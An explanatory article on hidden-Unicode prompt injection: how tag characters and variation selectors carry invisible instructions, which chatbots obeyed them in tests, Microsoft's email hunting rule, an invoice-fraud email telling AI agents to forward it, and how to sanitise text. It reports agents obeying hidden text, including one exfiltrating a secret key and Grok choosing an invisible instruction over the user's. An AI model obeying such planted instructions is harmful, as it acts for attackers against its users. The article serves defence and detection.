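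Gao and colleagues also tried a form of prompt injection. They asked the models to judge whether a film review was positive or negative, then added an instruction to check another text for spam instead. With 400 selectors from the search, all four models switched to the spam task in all 50 trials. Random selectors were enough to make Vicuna switch in 56% of trials and Mistral in 38%. Unlike Goodside's instruction, the one to switch tasks was visible to anyone reading the prompt. The hidden characters only made the models more likely to follow it.

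Decoding these strings doesn't help detect them. Converting each selector to a byte produces hundreds of bytes of nonsense, so a detector that raises an alarm only when it finds readable words will let the prompt through. Counting the selectors works much better. An emoji normally needs only one variation selector, and a second straight after the first has no defined purpose. Hundreds in a row after an ordinary letter would stand out even in a message full of emoji. They also take up more than 3,000 tokens, since most selectors become three or four tokens each.

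The paper mentions two possible defences, a perplexity filter on the input and a check for harmful content in the output, but tests neither. It also doesn't test removing the selectors. Removing them would leave only the original request, which three of the models never answered and Mistral answered 12% of the time.

### How companies treat invisible text

Companies have responded unevenly to Goodside's discovery. According to Candid.Technology's *AI chatbots vulnerable to data theft via hidden Unicode characters*, the ChatGPT website had stopped processing the characters by October 2024, and OpenAI's service for developers had stopped only recently. In late September, Microsoft began removing them from what users typed into Copilot. Rehberger says he told all the major model companies about the problem, most of them by early 2024. More than a year later, he wrote in *Amp Code* that only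 OpenAI seemed to have fixed it for everyone who builds on its models.

If a model's maker doesn't remove invisible characters, each developer using the model has to. Rehberger found that hidden text could make Sourcegraph's coding agent, Amp, look up a secret key on the user's computer and send it out in a web address. He reported this in June 2025, and Sourcegraph fixed it quickly, apparently by cleaning the input. Google's coding agent Jules had the same weakness, which Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* traces to the Gemini models behind it.

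In 2025 the security company FireTail tested several chatbots with tag characters. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by FireTail researcher vict0ni, describes sending a calendar invitation with the visible title "Meeting." Gemini read it to the recipient as "Meeting. It is optional." Hidden text could also change the organiser's name and the meeting link that Gemini reported, even if the recipient hadn't accepted the invitation. Google took a different view from OpenAI. It declined to treat the attack as a security bug and told FireTail that it "can only result in social engineering", meaning that it works by deceiving a person, according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. The example does involve deceiving a person, but that person is relying on Gemini's account of the meeting, which draws on text they can't see.

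Reports conflict on whether Anthropic's Claude obeys invisible text. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* lists Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot as safe in FireTail's tests, and Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek as vulnerable. But in *Scary Agent Skills*, Rehberger describes adding invisible instructions to a copy of a skill published by OpenAI. Claude Code, a coding agent he had set to run commands without asking, obeyed them and ran a command. When he tried again on 10 February 2026, Claude Code detected the hidden characters and refused every time, but the Claude website still had no such protection for skills.

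Differences between products probably explain much of the conflict, since a filter in one program doesn't protect people who use the same model through another. In Claude Code's source, zhanghandong found a module for removing hidden characters from the input. A comment in the code cites an earlier bug report that attackers could pass hidden instructions to Claude Desktop through a connection to outside tools.

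*On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) reports the most recent broad test. The researchers built a tool to help teachers spot students who paste an assignment into a chatbot and hand in the reply. It adds hidden tag text to the assignment, asking the model to include a reminder about honest work and a recognisable code at the end. This is a rare non-malicious use of hidden instructions, and they advise teachers to tell students about it. A detector that treats every long run of tag characters as malicious would flag these assignments too.

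| Company | Models in the July and August 2026 tests | Response to hidden tag text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | No sign of it in the reply |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Told the user about the hidden text and did not act on it |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | Obeyed in all six trials of each |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | Obeyed in all six trials |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 (235B) | Obeyed in every trial |
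| DeepSeek | V3 and V3.1 | Obeyed in fewer than half |
| Mistral | Large and Medium | No sign of it in the reply |
| Meta | Llama 3, Llama 4 Scout | No sign of it in the reply |

The ratings for the last four companies also draw on other people's published findings, so they are not purely the result of new trials.

If a reply shows no sign of the hidden text, a filter may have removed the text, or the model may have received it but not responded to it. Aiersilan and colleagues infer that a filter removed it for GPT-5.6 Sol, which matches Rehberger's account. For Llama, they suggest that the characters are lost in tokenization. That seems doubtful, because Gao and colleagues found that Llama's tokenizers turned variation selectors, which have very similar bytes, into several tokens each. Llama may well have received the hidden text and been unable to read it. If so, a more capable version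 could obey it even with the same tokenizer. Something similar seems to have happened with Alibaba's models, as the older Qwen2.5 received the text and ignored it but the larger Qwen3 obeyed it.

These rates of obeying are much higher than Graves found for models without hints. Aiersilan and colleagues rate Claude 3 to 4 as obeying every time, but in Graves's test, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 almost never obeyed without hints or tools. The kind of request may explain the gap. Graves's hidden text told the model to give a wrong answer, and a reply that also gave the right one didn't count as obeying. The teachers' text asked for a small addition to a reply that could otherwise do what the user wanted. Nobody seems to have tested the two kinds of request side by side. Neither study shows that a model would obey a hidden request to do something harmful.

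Aiersilan and colleagues also tested whether a visible instruction could override the hidden one. When the user told the model to ignore instructions inside the pasted text, or to treat that text as data, each model obeyed the hidden text in no more than one trial. Asking only for a clean answer, with no reminders or extra lines, worked on Gemini 3.6 Flash but not on the larger models. Grok 4.5 still followed the hidden text in five of six trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all six. On the Grok website, the model mentioned the conflicting instructions in its displayed reasoning and then chose the invisible one.

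Claude Opus 5's response is different because the model itself detected the hidden characters. It opened its reply with a warning that the message contained hidden instructions, and summarised them. This gives the user more information than silently removing the characters would, but it depends on the model detecting them every time. Nobody appears to have published how often it misses them or warns about a harmless emoji.

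Protection against tag characters doesn't necessarily extend to other invisible characters. GPT-5.2 could still decode bits encoded in zero-width characters when given hints and tools. FireTail's *Peek a boo 🫣 emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026) reports a January test of messages spelled in variation selectors behind an emoji. Gemini followed the messages, and Grok did on the second attempt, but ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's model did not. An analyst reading a log of these conversations would have seen only the emoji.

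## Microsoft's search for tag characters in email

Microsoft searched for tag characters in mail passing through Defender for Office 365, its email-security service for organisations, as part of a project to protect AI assistants from prompt injection. Kochavi and Wolstencroft reported in September 2026 that the search mostly found phishing emails. It provides the best evidence of how often hidden text appears in real messages and how much of it targets a model. Tests on chatbots can't measure either, because they only measure whether a model obeys hidden text that a researcher has given it.

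The team used a hunting signature, a rule that picks out messages for analysts to study without necessarily blocking them. A false positive at this stage takes up some of an analyst's time but doesn't stop anyone from receiving an email, so the team could start with a crude rule and refine it.

### The flags of England, Scotland and Wales

The first version flagged any message that contained a code point from U+E0000 to U+E007F. It kept flagging a small number of legitimate messages, and Microsoft found that all of them contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales.

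Unicode spells most flags with a two-letter country code, using special letters that software replaces with a picture. England, Scotland and Wales don't have country codes of their own, so their flags start with a plain black flag and continue with tag characters that name the region. The Welsh flag has seven code points:

| Code point | Character |
|---|---|
| U+1F3F4 | Black flag, the only visible part |
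| U+E0067 | Tag letter g |
| U+E0062 | Tag letter b |
| U+E0077 | Tag letter w |
| U+E006C | Tag letter l |
| U+E0073 | Tag letter s |
| U+E007F | Cancel tag, which ends the sequence |

The letters spell "gbwls", from "gb", the country code of the United Kingdom, and "wls", for Wales. A phone that recognises the whole sequence shows a red dragon, while other phones usually show the black flag. The letters are "gbeng" for England's flag and "gbsct" for Scotland's.

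An attacker would spell a hidden instruction with the same invisible letters that encode the flag emoji, so a rule that checks only the range of code points will match both. Cisco's threshold solves this only for messages with a single flag. Microsoft instead excluded the three flag sequences, so its rule ignores a row of Welsh flags but can still catch a single stray tag character. The exclusion has to cover only those sequences, because a rule that skipped every message containing a flag would also miss anything hidden elsewhere in the message.

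Legitimate emails can contain tag characters because some flag emoji, such as the Welsh flag, are encoded with them. IRONSCALES, an email-security company that analysed a phishing email containing tag characters, wrote that no legitimate email has a reason to include them. A filter built on that assumption would block legitimate emails that contain these flags.

Most of the messages left after excluding the flags were harmless too. They came from email-security gateways (systems that scan mail on its way to an organisation), from mailbox providers, and from security or AI researchers forwarding or testing messages that contained tag characters. Microsoft doesn't explain how the characters got into the gateways' messages. At this point the rule had low precision for attacks of any kind, but Microsoft considered the result a good baseline. A sudden increase is easy to spot if few messages contain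 tag characters on an ordinary day.

### The surge of February 2026

The increase came on a Monday.

| Date in 2026 | Messages flagged |
|---|---|
| Sunday 8 February | About 21,000 |
| Monday 9 February | Over 1.3 million |
| Wednesday 11 February | Over 2.3 million |
| Thursday 26 February | 2.37 million, the highest count |
| Weekdays in late March | Roughly 80% fewer than in the first weeks |
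| After Friday 15 May | A sharp fall, then low numbers until mid-June |

The senders were active on weekdays and almost stopped at weekends, which Microsoft considers typical of scheduled bulk mailing. Since 8 February was a Sunday, comparing it with the next day could exaggerate the increase. But Microsoft's chart also shows low counts throughout the week before.

It is unclear how low the count was before the surge. The chart's caption describes "a low-thousands baseline through February 8", which doesn't fit the figure of 21,000 for that day. The caption also says the count then rose roughly a hundredfold. An increase from 21,000 to 1.3 million is 62-fold, while one from 3,000 would be more than 400-fold, so the higher starting figure fits better. Perhaps some of the new mail had already arrived on 8 February, or perhaps one of the numbers is a mistake. The surge was real either way, but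 the difference matters more on ordinary days, when an analyst might have either 3,000 or 21,000 messages to look through.

The flagged messages that the researchers sampled offered business loans and credit lines, and contained no instructions to an AI assistant. The senders had put an invisible tag space, U+E0020, inside words that a spam filter might look for. "Funding" became "fun", a tag space and "ding". The recipient still read "funding", but a filter searching for those seven letters in a row would not find them. The trick can also affect machine-learning filters, because the tag space breaks a familiar token into pieces that rarely appeared in the training data.

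The email that IRONSCALES analysed, which offered up to $2 million in funding, also contained tag spaces, with three in "credit" and others in "rates", "million" and "terms". It almost certainly belonged to the campaign that Microsoft found. It came through the same email-marketing service, ActiveCampaign, and from the block of internet addresses that sent about 92% of the campaign's mail in two weeks that Microsoft measured. Its link also contained the name of a sender domain on Microsoft's list.

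ActiveCampaign is a legitimate company with many ordinary customers, which made the emails harder to block by their origin. IRONSCALES's example passed all three standard checks that an email comes from the domain it names. The senders also spread their messages over many domains. On 9 February Microsoft counted 148 with finance-themed names, and the busiest sent only 30,442 of the flagged messages, about 2% of the day's total. However, the names were easy to recognise as a group because the top 20 were built from just 28 words, such as "capital", "boost" and "guardian".

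Splitting words with invisible characters is an old technique. *Phishing Attack Uses Invisible Characters in Email Subject Lines to Bypass Filters* (Apostol, 2025) described a campaign that put soft hyphens (characters that mark where a word may break at the end of a line) throughout its subject lines. Microsoft considers the 2026 campaign new in its use of tag characters and its scale. It notes that research on prompt injection had recently made these characters well known, which may have given the senders the idea.

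### A sign of abuse or a sign of prompt injection

Microsoft attributes roughly 96% of the flagged email volume to the finance-themed phishing. The rest came from unrelated senders, mainly security gateways and personal mailbox providers. The rule's precision in detecting abuse was therefore about 96%.

The search had close to zero precision as a detector of prompt injection. The sampled messages contained no hidden instructions, and if the whole campaign was like the sample, any injections must have been among the 4% of messages outside it. Most of those probably had innocent explanations. These estimates are somewhat uncertain because Microsoft identified the phishing by sender domain, without reading every message, and doesn't give its sample size. A handful of injections could have gone unnoticed among millions of emails, but they would not have changed the precision much.

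*Prompt injection vs. scanner evasion*, by Mimecast, another email-security company, draws the same distinction. It says that most of the invisible text security teams find is there to get past scanners, and that hidden text counts as prompt injection only if it is an instruction meant to manipulate AI. *Obfuscated Files or Information*, an entry in MITRE's widely used catalogue of attack techniques, also treats invisible Unicode as a general way to hide malicious content in files, scripts and text. Microsoft's post says the senders were not smuggling messages, but it lists the campaign under a category called "LLM Prompt Obfuscation". A count of attacks on AI based on that label would include millions of emails that weren't aimed at AI.

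Even the 96% depends on how much phishing the senders produced. Suppose the rule flags 20,000 harmless emails every day, and 10 more emails a day contain a real hidden instruction. The figure of 10 is invented to illustrate the effect.

| Situation | Phishing emails a day | Precision for abuse | Precision for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the campaign | 2,350,000 | 99% | 1 in 237,000 |
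| Late March | 380,000 | 95% | 1 in 40,000 |
| Phishers stop using tag characters | 0 | 0.05% | 1 in 2,000 |

The rule, the harmless emails and the injections are the same in all three rows. When the phishing stops, the rule becomes almost useless as a sign of abuse but somewhat better as a sign of prompt injection, because injections make up a larger share of the flagged emails. If the daily background were 3,000 emails, as the chart's caption implies, the last figure would improve to about 1 in 300. An analyst could then find the injections with some patience, or with a second check that sorts the flagged messages automatically.

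Microsoft describes tag characters as a high-confidence signal with few false positives. This is reasonable in that very few ordinary emails contain them, but the quiet period before February showed that this doesn't mean most flagged emails are attacks. For higher precision, Microsoft recommends searching for tag characters together with finance-themed sender names, and using the sending infrastructure as further evidence. This should work well against the loan emails, but it wouldn't help find prompt injections from other senders.

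### What the rule added, and what happened when the trick stopped

Over 99% of the messages triggered other Microsoft protections that didn't depend on the tag characters. These included checks on the reputation of senders and links, machine-learning classifiers, and tests for impersonated brands. Defender can also extract the words from a picture of the message, where the invisible characters make no difference. The tag rule was therefore essential for less than 1% of the messages, if any. On the busiest day that could still have been up to 24,000 emails, but Microsoft doesn't say how many of them the rule caught.

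The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* concluded that the campaign had failed. Microsoft's figures support that only for its own customers, and only partly, because a flagged email is not always blocked. According to IRONSCALES, Microsoft's filter gave one of the emails a spam score of 6, which marked it as suspicious but did not block it. IRONSCALES caught that email because other organisations had already reported the website it led to. Nobody has published how many of the emails reached people with simpler filters.

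ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that it had tested the technique on its own moderation system. The system gave messages the same verdicts with or without the invisible characters, and it treated heavy use of them as suspicious. So the trick may not have helped the senders get past ActiveCampaign's moderation, although they did send millions of messages a day through the service.

Fortra, a security company, had documented the campaign as a phishing operation with a US Small Business Administration theme before the senders began using tag characters. The senders continued the campaign after largely abandoning the characters in May. A search for tag characters would have found nearly all the emails that used them during those fourteen weeks, but it would have missed most of the campaign afterwards. A fall in flagged messages can therefore mean that an attack has ended or just that it has changed.

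Other features of the emails lasted longer. The searches Microsoft offers its customers look for domain names built from three or more finance words and a pattern in the technical return address. About 98.5% of the measured messages had the address pattern. The searches don't use tag characters, partly because the database they run on doesn't contain the text of the emails. They can also produce false positives, because ActiveCampaign's other customers share the same address pattern and tracking links. Microsoft warns against treating a tracking link alone as evidence of an attack.

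Senders can also split words without tag characters. IRONSCALES found a fake invoice with a zero-width non-joiner between every letter of the text. A search for tag characters would miss it, and a search for any zero-width non-joiner would flag ordinary Persian text. A rule could instead look for the character between Latin letters, where it rarely has a purpose. IRONSCALES also found a fake bill for antivirus software with visible digits inside the words. The sender apparently expected worried readers to skim past them. A search for hidden characters would not catch that email, because the digits were visible.

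Microsoft's broader advice is to remove invisible characters before checking for keywords, so that it matters less which characters an attacker uses. The tag rule is still worth running because it takes few resources and makes tag characters risky to use for hiding text. But it helped mainly by alerting the researchers to a campaign that they could then track by other means.

### An invoice with a real hidden instruction

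On 22 October 2026 Sublime Security, which makes email filters, found a fraud campaign that did use tag characters to give instructions to an AI. It reported the campaign four days later in *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents* on its blog, *Sublime thoughts*. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the emails in detail.

The emails went mainly to financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts. Each contained an invoice for around $88,000, supposedly from a North American cybersecurity company. The sender posed as a chief executive or co-founder of the recipient's own company, added a fake email thread to make the request look routine, and offered a short-lived 10% discount. These are ordinary invoice fraud tactics aimed at a person.

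The attacker wrote the instruction in tag characters and placed it in a part of the email that the page's styling made invisible. Any AI agent reading the message was instructed to forward it, with the PDF invoice attached, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the same company. An agent that obeyed could have put the invoice in the queue for payment, though it would not have paid anything itself. The invoice would have come from a colleague's mailbox, which might have made it more convincing.

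Trent says that Sublime tried the message on several models. Some left out the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some flagged the attack and recommended reporting it. Trent doesn't describe any model forwarding the email or any company paying the invoice. The case is good evidence that criminals now write hidden instructions for email agents, but not that the instructions work.

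Microsoft's rule would detect an email like this because it matches any tag character outside the three flag emojis, but the email would be hard to notice among the other matches. A small campaign aimed at finance staff would hardly change a daily count of 21,000, and in February it would have been hard to distinguish from the loan emails. The surge was easy to find because it was enormous, while a carefully targeted injection might consist of a few messages.

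Decoding the tag characters makes the difference much clearer. The table includes non-malicious instructions to an AI that teachers can hide in assignments.

| Message | What the tag characters spell | Longest unbroken run | Malicious? | Instruction to an AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email with a Welsh flag | "gbwls", plus an end marker | 6 | No | No |
| Loan phishing | Single spaces | 1 | Yes | No |
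| Fake invoice | An order to forward the email | More than 70 | Yes | Yes |
| Teacher's assignment | A request to add a reminder about honest work | Long | No | Yes |

The length of the longest run would separate the invoice from the flag and the loan emails without anyone reading them. Rehberger's scanner for AI skills already uses run length. It would ignore the loan emails unless they contained more than 100 scattered tag characters, which is sensible for finding hidden instructions but not for stopping phishing. Neither Microsoft nor Sublime has published a count of flagged emails by run length, so there is no measured precision for such a rule. The assignment shows why a person or another program still has to judge what a decoded message is for.

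Besides tag characters, Sublime's filter detected the hidden instruction in the email's code, the request for money from an untrusted first-time sender, and the fake thread. Several of those signs would have been present even if the attacker hadn't addressed an AI, so a filter not designed to detect prompt injection might also have caught the fraud.

Many injections in email don't use tag characters. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 with a large block of text, hidden from the reader by the page layout, that included an instruction to classify the email as harmless. The text used ordinary letters, so a search for unusual code points would have found nothing. In October 2026, Mascellino reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda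 had also found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants.

Until the invoice campaign, Sublime had mostly seen attempts to fool security tools. Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in June, in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, that these made up almost all the prompt injection the company was finding in real email. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls attempts to fool security tools "indirect" injections and attempts to make an assistant take an action, such as forwarding mail, "direct" ones. Under the more common definition, both are indirect because a stranger planted the text. This difference matters when comparing companies' counts.

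Some of what Sublime Security calls prompt injection doesn't contain an instruction either. Sublime found a phishing email in which an attacker had hidden text copied from a harmless newsletter, hoping that an AI filter would take the whole message for a newsletter. Sublime's filter flagged the email for impersonating a brand and for its urgent language and suspicious links. A researcher from the company told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen distinct cases of such hidden text in one week, and had not seen it work.

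## Removing hidden characters before text is checked

Microsoft advises developers to remove invisible characters before checking for keywords, but leaves them to decide which characters to remove, and when. Amazon Web Services has published code for removing hidden characters in *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*. The code removes very few kinds of character, so it does little harm to ordinary text but leaves most hidden characters in place.

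### The AWS method

The code runs after an application receives text and before the model reads it. AWS suggests running it on Lambda, a service that starts a short program whenever another service passes it something. The program goes through the text one code point at a time and drops two groups:

- tag characters, from U+E0000 to U+E007F
- surrogates, from U+D800 to U+DFFF

Surrogates are code points that Unicode reserves for UTF-16, a format used by Java and many other systems. A UTF-16 unit can't hold a number above U+FFFF, so UTF-16 writes each higher code point, including every tag character, as a pair of units called a high surrogate and a low surrogate. A surrogate is not a character by itself, so an unpaired one has no meaning and usually appears as a question mark.

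AWS gives these surrogate pairs as its reason for repeating the pass in Java. When a program removes a pair, the surrogates on either side can join to form a new tag character, just as deleting "ab" from "aabb" leaves "ab". AWS shows that a Java filter often recommended online fails in this way because it goes through the text only once. AWS's own version repeats until a pass changes nothing. One pass of that version should be enough, though, because it also removes unpaired surrogates, so none are left to join.

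Python doesn't combine surrogates, so AWS's Python version makes a single pass. It still removes surrogates because AWS found that many models can combine adjacent ones.

Here is the effect on the word "tea" with an invisible tag space after the "t":

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| On screen | tea | tea |
| Code points | U+0074, U+E0020, U+0065, U+0061 | U+0074, U+0065, U+0061 |
| Bytes in UTF-8 | 7 | 3 |
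| Search for "tea" | No match | Match |

If the hidden character were a zero-width space, all four code points would remain and the search would still fail. The code also leaves in variation selectors, direction marks and soft hyphens. It would stop an instruction written in tag characters, but not the bits encoded in zero-width characters that GPT-5.2 decoded in Graves's test, or the instruction hidden in variation selectors that Gemini followed in FireTail's.

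The Java version also deletes some visible characters by mistake. When it checks for surrogates, it reads only the last four digits of each code point, so it treats U+1D800 as U+D800. This deletes all of Sutton SignWriting, a script for writing sign languages, and 2,048 rare East Asian characters from U+2D800 to U+2DFFF. The Python version compares the full number, so it doesn't have this fault.

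AWS offers blocking as an alternative. In Bedrock Guardrails, its filtering service for AI applications, a developer can describe a forbidden topic with a definition and some sample phrases. The service then blocks the whole prompt or reply if it matches, so AWS recommends testing the rule on normal traffic for false positives. Five of AWS's samples are meant to show tag characters as surrogate pairs, but the pairs encode variation selectors between U+E0120 and U+E017F and need correcting before use. A rule based on the uncorrected samples might flag Japanese names.

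### What normalisation changes

Many developers already run another cleaning step called normalisation. Unicode often allows more than one way to write the same text. For example, "é" can be a single code point or an "e" followed by a separate accent. Normalisation converts the alternatives to one form so that a program can compare them. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four forms.

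| Form | "é" | "ﬁ" as a single character | Zero-width space | Cyrillic "а" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | One code point | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| NFD | Letter and accent | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| NFKC | One code point | "f" and "i" | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| NFKD | Letter and accent | "f" and "i" | Unchanged | Unchanged |

None of the four Unicode normalisation forms removes tag characters, joiners, direction marks or variation selectors. Normalisation replaces a character only if Unicode lists an equivalent for it, and Unicode lists none for these.

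The Unicode normalization forms NFKC and NFKD also replace characters that differ from ordinary ones mainly in style, such as circled numbers and the wide Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting. This helps a keyword filter, because "ｔｅａ" becomes "tea", but it can also change the meaning of a text by turning 2⁵ (32) into 25. A program can't reverse the change, because "25" doesn't show that the 5 was raised. The Unicode Consortium warns developers not to apply these forms blindly to arbitrary text.

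The best starting point for a list of invisible characters to remove is the Unicode property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, which marks the characters that software should not display if it doesn't support them. According to the Unicode Consortium, it covers almost all format characters and every variation selector, including the 256 that a search of the "Control" and "Format" categories misses. It leaves out some visible "Format" characters, such as certain Arabic signs written with numbers, which a filter would delete if it removed the whole category. Backspaces and other control characters don't have the property, so a filter needs a separate rule for them.

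### Look-alike letters

The Cyrillic "а" survives normalisation because it is a different letter from the Latin "a", however similar the two look. To compare strings by appearance, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) reduces each one to a "skeleton" in four steps:

1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Remove every character with the default-ignorable property.
3. Replace each remaining character with the standard representative of the characters that look like it.
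4. Convert the result to NFD again.

Two strings with the same skeleton are "confusable", such as the English word "scope" and a string of five Cyrillic letters that looks the same. For text that may run from right to left, the procedure first puts the characters in the order they would appear on screen.

A skeleton is useful only for comparison. The skeleton of "A1" is "Al", with a lowercase L, so a model given skeletons would receive corrupted numbers.

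A simpler test looks for words that mix alphabets. It catches a Cyrillic letter in the middle of "paypal" but misses the "scope" example, which is Cyrillic throughout. Another test looks for any word that resembles one in another alphabet. The Unicode Consortium expects this test to flag many legitimate strings, because so many Latin and Cyrillic letters look alike, and suggests using context to tell legitimate strings from suspicious ones. For example, the Latin word "circle" is normal in a web address ending in .com, and its Cyrillic lookalike is normal before .рф, Russia's Cyrillic ending. A browser might warn the user if either word appeared with the other's ending.

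These rules are for identifiers, such as web addresses and account names, where a person can usually choose a different spelling. A prompt is ordinary writing, and a Russian word in it that resembles an English one is normally just a Russian word. A look-alike test is therefore more useful for the sender's address in an email than for the body of the email.

The look-alike data also changes. Constable (2026), in *Unicode 18.0 Beta Review Opens for Feedback*, announced "significant revisions" to it for the Unicode version released in September. Any program that stores skeletons must recompute them after an update. Normalisation, by contrast, always gives the same result for characters that both the old and new versions contain. Older advice can also mislead. The Unicode Consortium warns in its *Stabilized Technical Report* notice that nobody has maintained its earlier security guide since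 2014 and that parts of it may conflict with current standards.

### Why the order matters

A filter's result applies only to the version of the text it checked. For example, an application might block the word "soup", but a user could send it with a hidden character after the "s".

| Order of steps | What the filter checks | What the model reads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check, then remove | "s", hidden character, "oup" | "soup" | The filter misses the word |
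| Remove, then check | "soup" | "soup" | The filter catches the word |
| Check a cleaned copy, then send the original | "soup" | "s", hidden character, "oup" | The filter catches the word, but would miss a message written entirely in hidden characters |

Checking text before removing hidden characters is worse than not removing them at all, because the removal rejoins a blocked word that those characters had split, after the filter has already passed it. If the filter checks a cleaned copy but the model receives the original, an instruction written in tag characters disappears from the filter's copy and reaches the model intact. Removing the characters first, then checking the cleaned text and sending that same text to the model, avoids both problems.

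Web developers have for years made the same mistake of checking text before normalising it. UnicodeFYI's *The Unicode Odyssey* describes applications that check a file path for dangerous patterns, store it, and normalise it only when they use it. A look-alike character can pass the check, and normalisation then turns it into the forbidden one.

Cleaning steps can also interfere with each other if they run in the wrong order. For example, "café" can be written with a separate accent after the "e" and a zero-width space between the two. If a program converts this to NFC before removing the space, the space stops the "e" and the accent from combining. The cleaned word then has five code points and doesn't match a blocklist entry for the four-code-point "café". The entry does match if the program removes the space first, because NFC can then combine the letter and the accent.

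The result can depend on whether look-alike mapping or NFKC is applied first. paultendo, in *confusable detection without nfkc*, reports 31 characters that the two convert differently. One is "ſ", the long s of old printed books. NFKC converts it to "s", but the look-alike data converted it to "f", at least before the Unicode 18.0 revisions. A program could therefore read "ſoup" as "soup" or "foup". The Unicode Consortium's procedure avoids this conflict by using NFD, which doesn't change the long s, so only the look-alike step converts it.

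Joining pieces of text into a prompt can also undo normalisation. Two pieces may each be in NFC, but if one ends in "e" and the next begins with a combining accent, the joined text is not in NFC. Applications routinely build prompts from a user's message, retrieved documents and tool results, so they need to normalise and check the text again after joining it.

Trained classifiers have the same problem as blocklists. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested five classifiers on injections with altered characters. The classifiers' average miss rates ranged from about 20% to 88%.

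### What removal costs

Getting the order right makes removal more effective, but doesn't reduce the damage to legitimate text. A filter that deleted every invisible character would have these effects:

| Text | Invisible character | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Persian word meaning "a letter" | Zero-width non-joiner | The word means "names of" |
| Malayalam word for "eyewitness" | Zero-width non-joiner | The spelling is wrong |
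| "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala | Zero-width joiner | "Sri" has an unacceptable shape |
| Woman scientist emoji | Zero-width joiner | A woman next to a microscope |
| "C++" in a Hebrew sentence | Left-to-right mark | The screen may show "++C" |
| Red heart emoji | Variation selector | The heart may turn plain black |
| Chinese character in a Japanese name | Variation selector | The character may take a different form |

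The Persian, Malayalam and Sinhala examples come from the Unicode Consortium. In the Sinhala example, the name is still legible without the ordinary space between its two words, so the invisible character affects the name's appearance more than the space does.

The Persian example is the most serious for a language model. The two words have the same six letters and differ only in the non-joiner, so removing it gives the model the other word. The model then has to infer from the rest of the sentence that the word is wrong. Testing the filter on English would not reveal this fault.

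Removing direction marks mainly harms people who read the cleaned text later, for instance when an assistant quotes a Hebrew email back to its owner. The model reads text in its stored order, so it gets "C++" with or without the marks. An application can largely avoid the harm by sending the cleaned version to the model and showing users the original, although the original might hide something from them.

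Removing a variation selector usually changes only how a character looks. The basic character appears instead, as it already does in software that doesn't support the variant. This hardly matters in a form letter, but a Japanese customer may care which variant of a character a bank prints in their name.

According to the Unicode Consortium, zero-width spaces mark word boundaries in Thai, Khmer, Myanmar and Japanese, which don't put visible spaces between words. Without them, the text looks the same until a line breaks in the wrong place. UnicodeFYI explains that organisations also trace leaks by putting a different pattern of invisible characters in each copy of a confidential document, and cleaning the document erases that pattern.

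AWS's code causes none of these losses, because the characters involved are all outside its two ranges. AWS says users lose only a few flag emoji, which turn into plain black flags. To catch more kinds of hidden text without the losses listed in the table, a filter has to check where each character appears.

### Rules that depend on context

The Unicode Consortium has precise rules of this kind for the two joiners. It excludes both from identifiers by default, but lets developers who want to support more languages allow them in three places:

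- a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian
- a non-joiner between letters in an Indic script, after a virama (a mark that cancels a consonant's built-in vowel)
- a joiner after a virama, unless a vowel sign follows

The rules preserve the Persian, Malayalam and Sinhala words in the table. They reject a joiner inside "tea", because Latin letters don't connect this way and have no virama. They would also reject the joiner in the woman scientist emoji, since emoji rarely belong in identifiers. A filter for chat messages would need to permit the emoji sequences that Unicode lists.

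A joiner may serve no purpose even where the rules allow it. Tamil needs a joiner in only one special case, so most of the permitted Tamil sequences look the same with or without it. The Consortium suggests a stricter rule for such scripts. The test slows a program only slightly, because it has to run only when the program finds a joiner, and joiners are rare.

In March 2026, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, proposed a broader test for "misplaced" invisible characters. They named prompt injection as one of the dangers. Their definition included:

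- a variation selector that doesn't directly follow a character it could modify
- a tag character that isn't part of a valid flag emoji
- an invisible character that repeats the one before it, except in a tag sequence
- a Hangul filler (an invisible placeholder in Korean text) with no Korean letter beside it

This test would catch an instruction in tag characters and all but the first of the 800 selectors that Gao and colleagues added to their requests. It is less effective against zero-width bits. Of the 16 invisible characters that spelled "Hi" earlier, only six repeat the one before, so the test would miss the other ten. Six are enough to flag the text, but deleting only those would leave most of the sequence in place. A filter that finds several misplaced characters should therefore treat the whole run as suspicious.

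The proposal also accepts a single variation selector after any ordinary letter, even if the pair has no meaning yet, because Unicode may assign it one later. A filter can be stricter and accept only pairs on Unicode's published lists, but then somebody has to update the lists. In April the committee that maintains Unicode accepted 17 new pairs for the strokes of Chinese characters, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 187* (2026).

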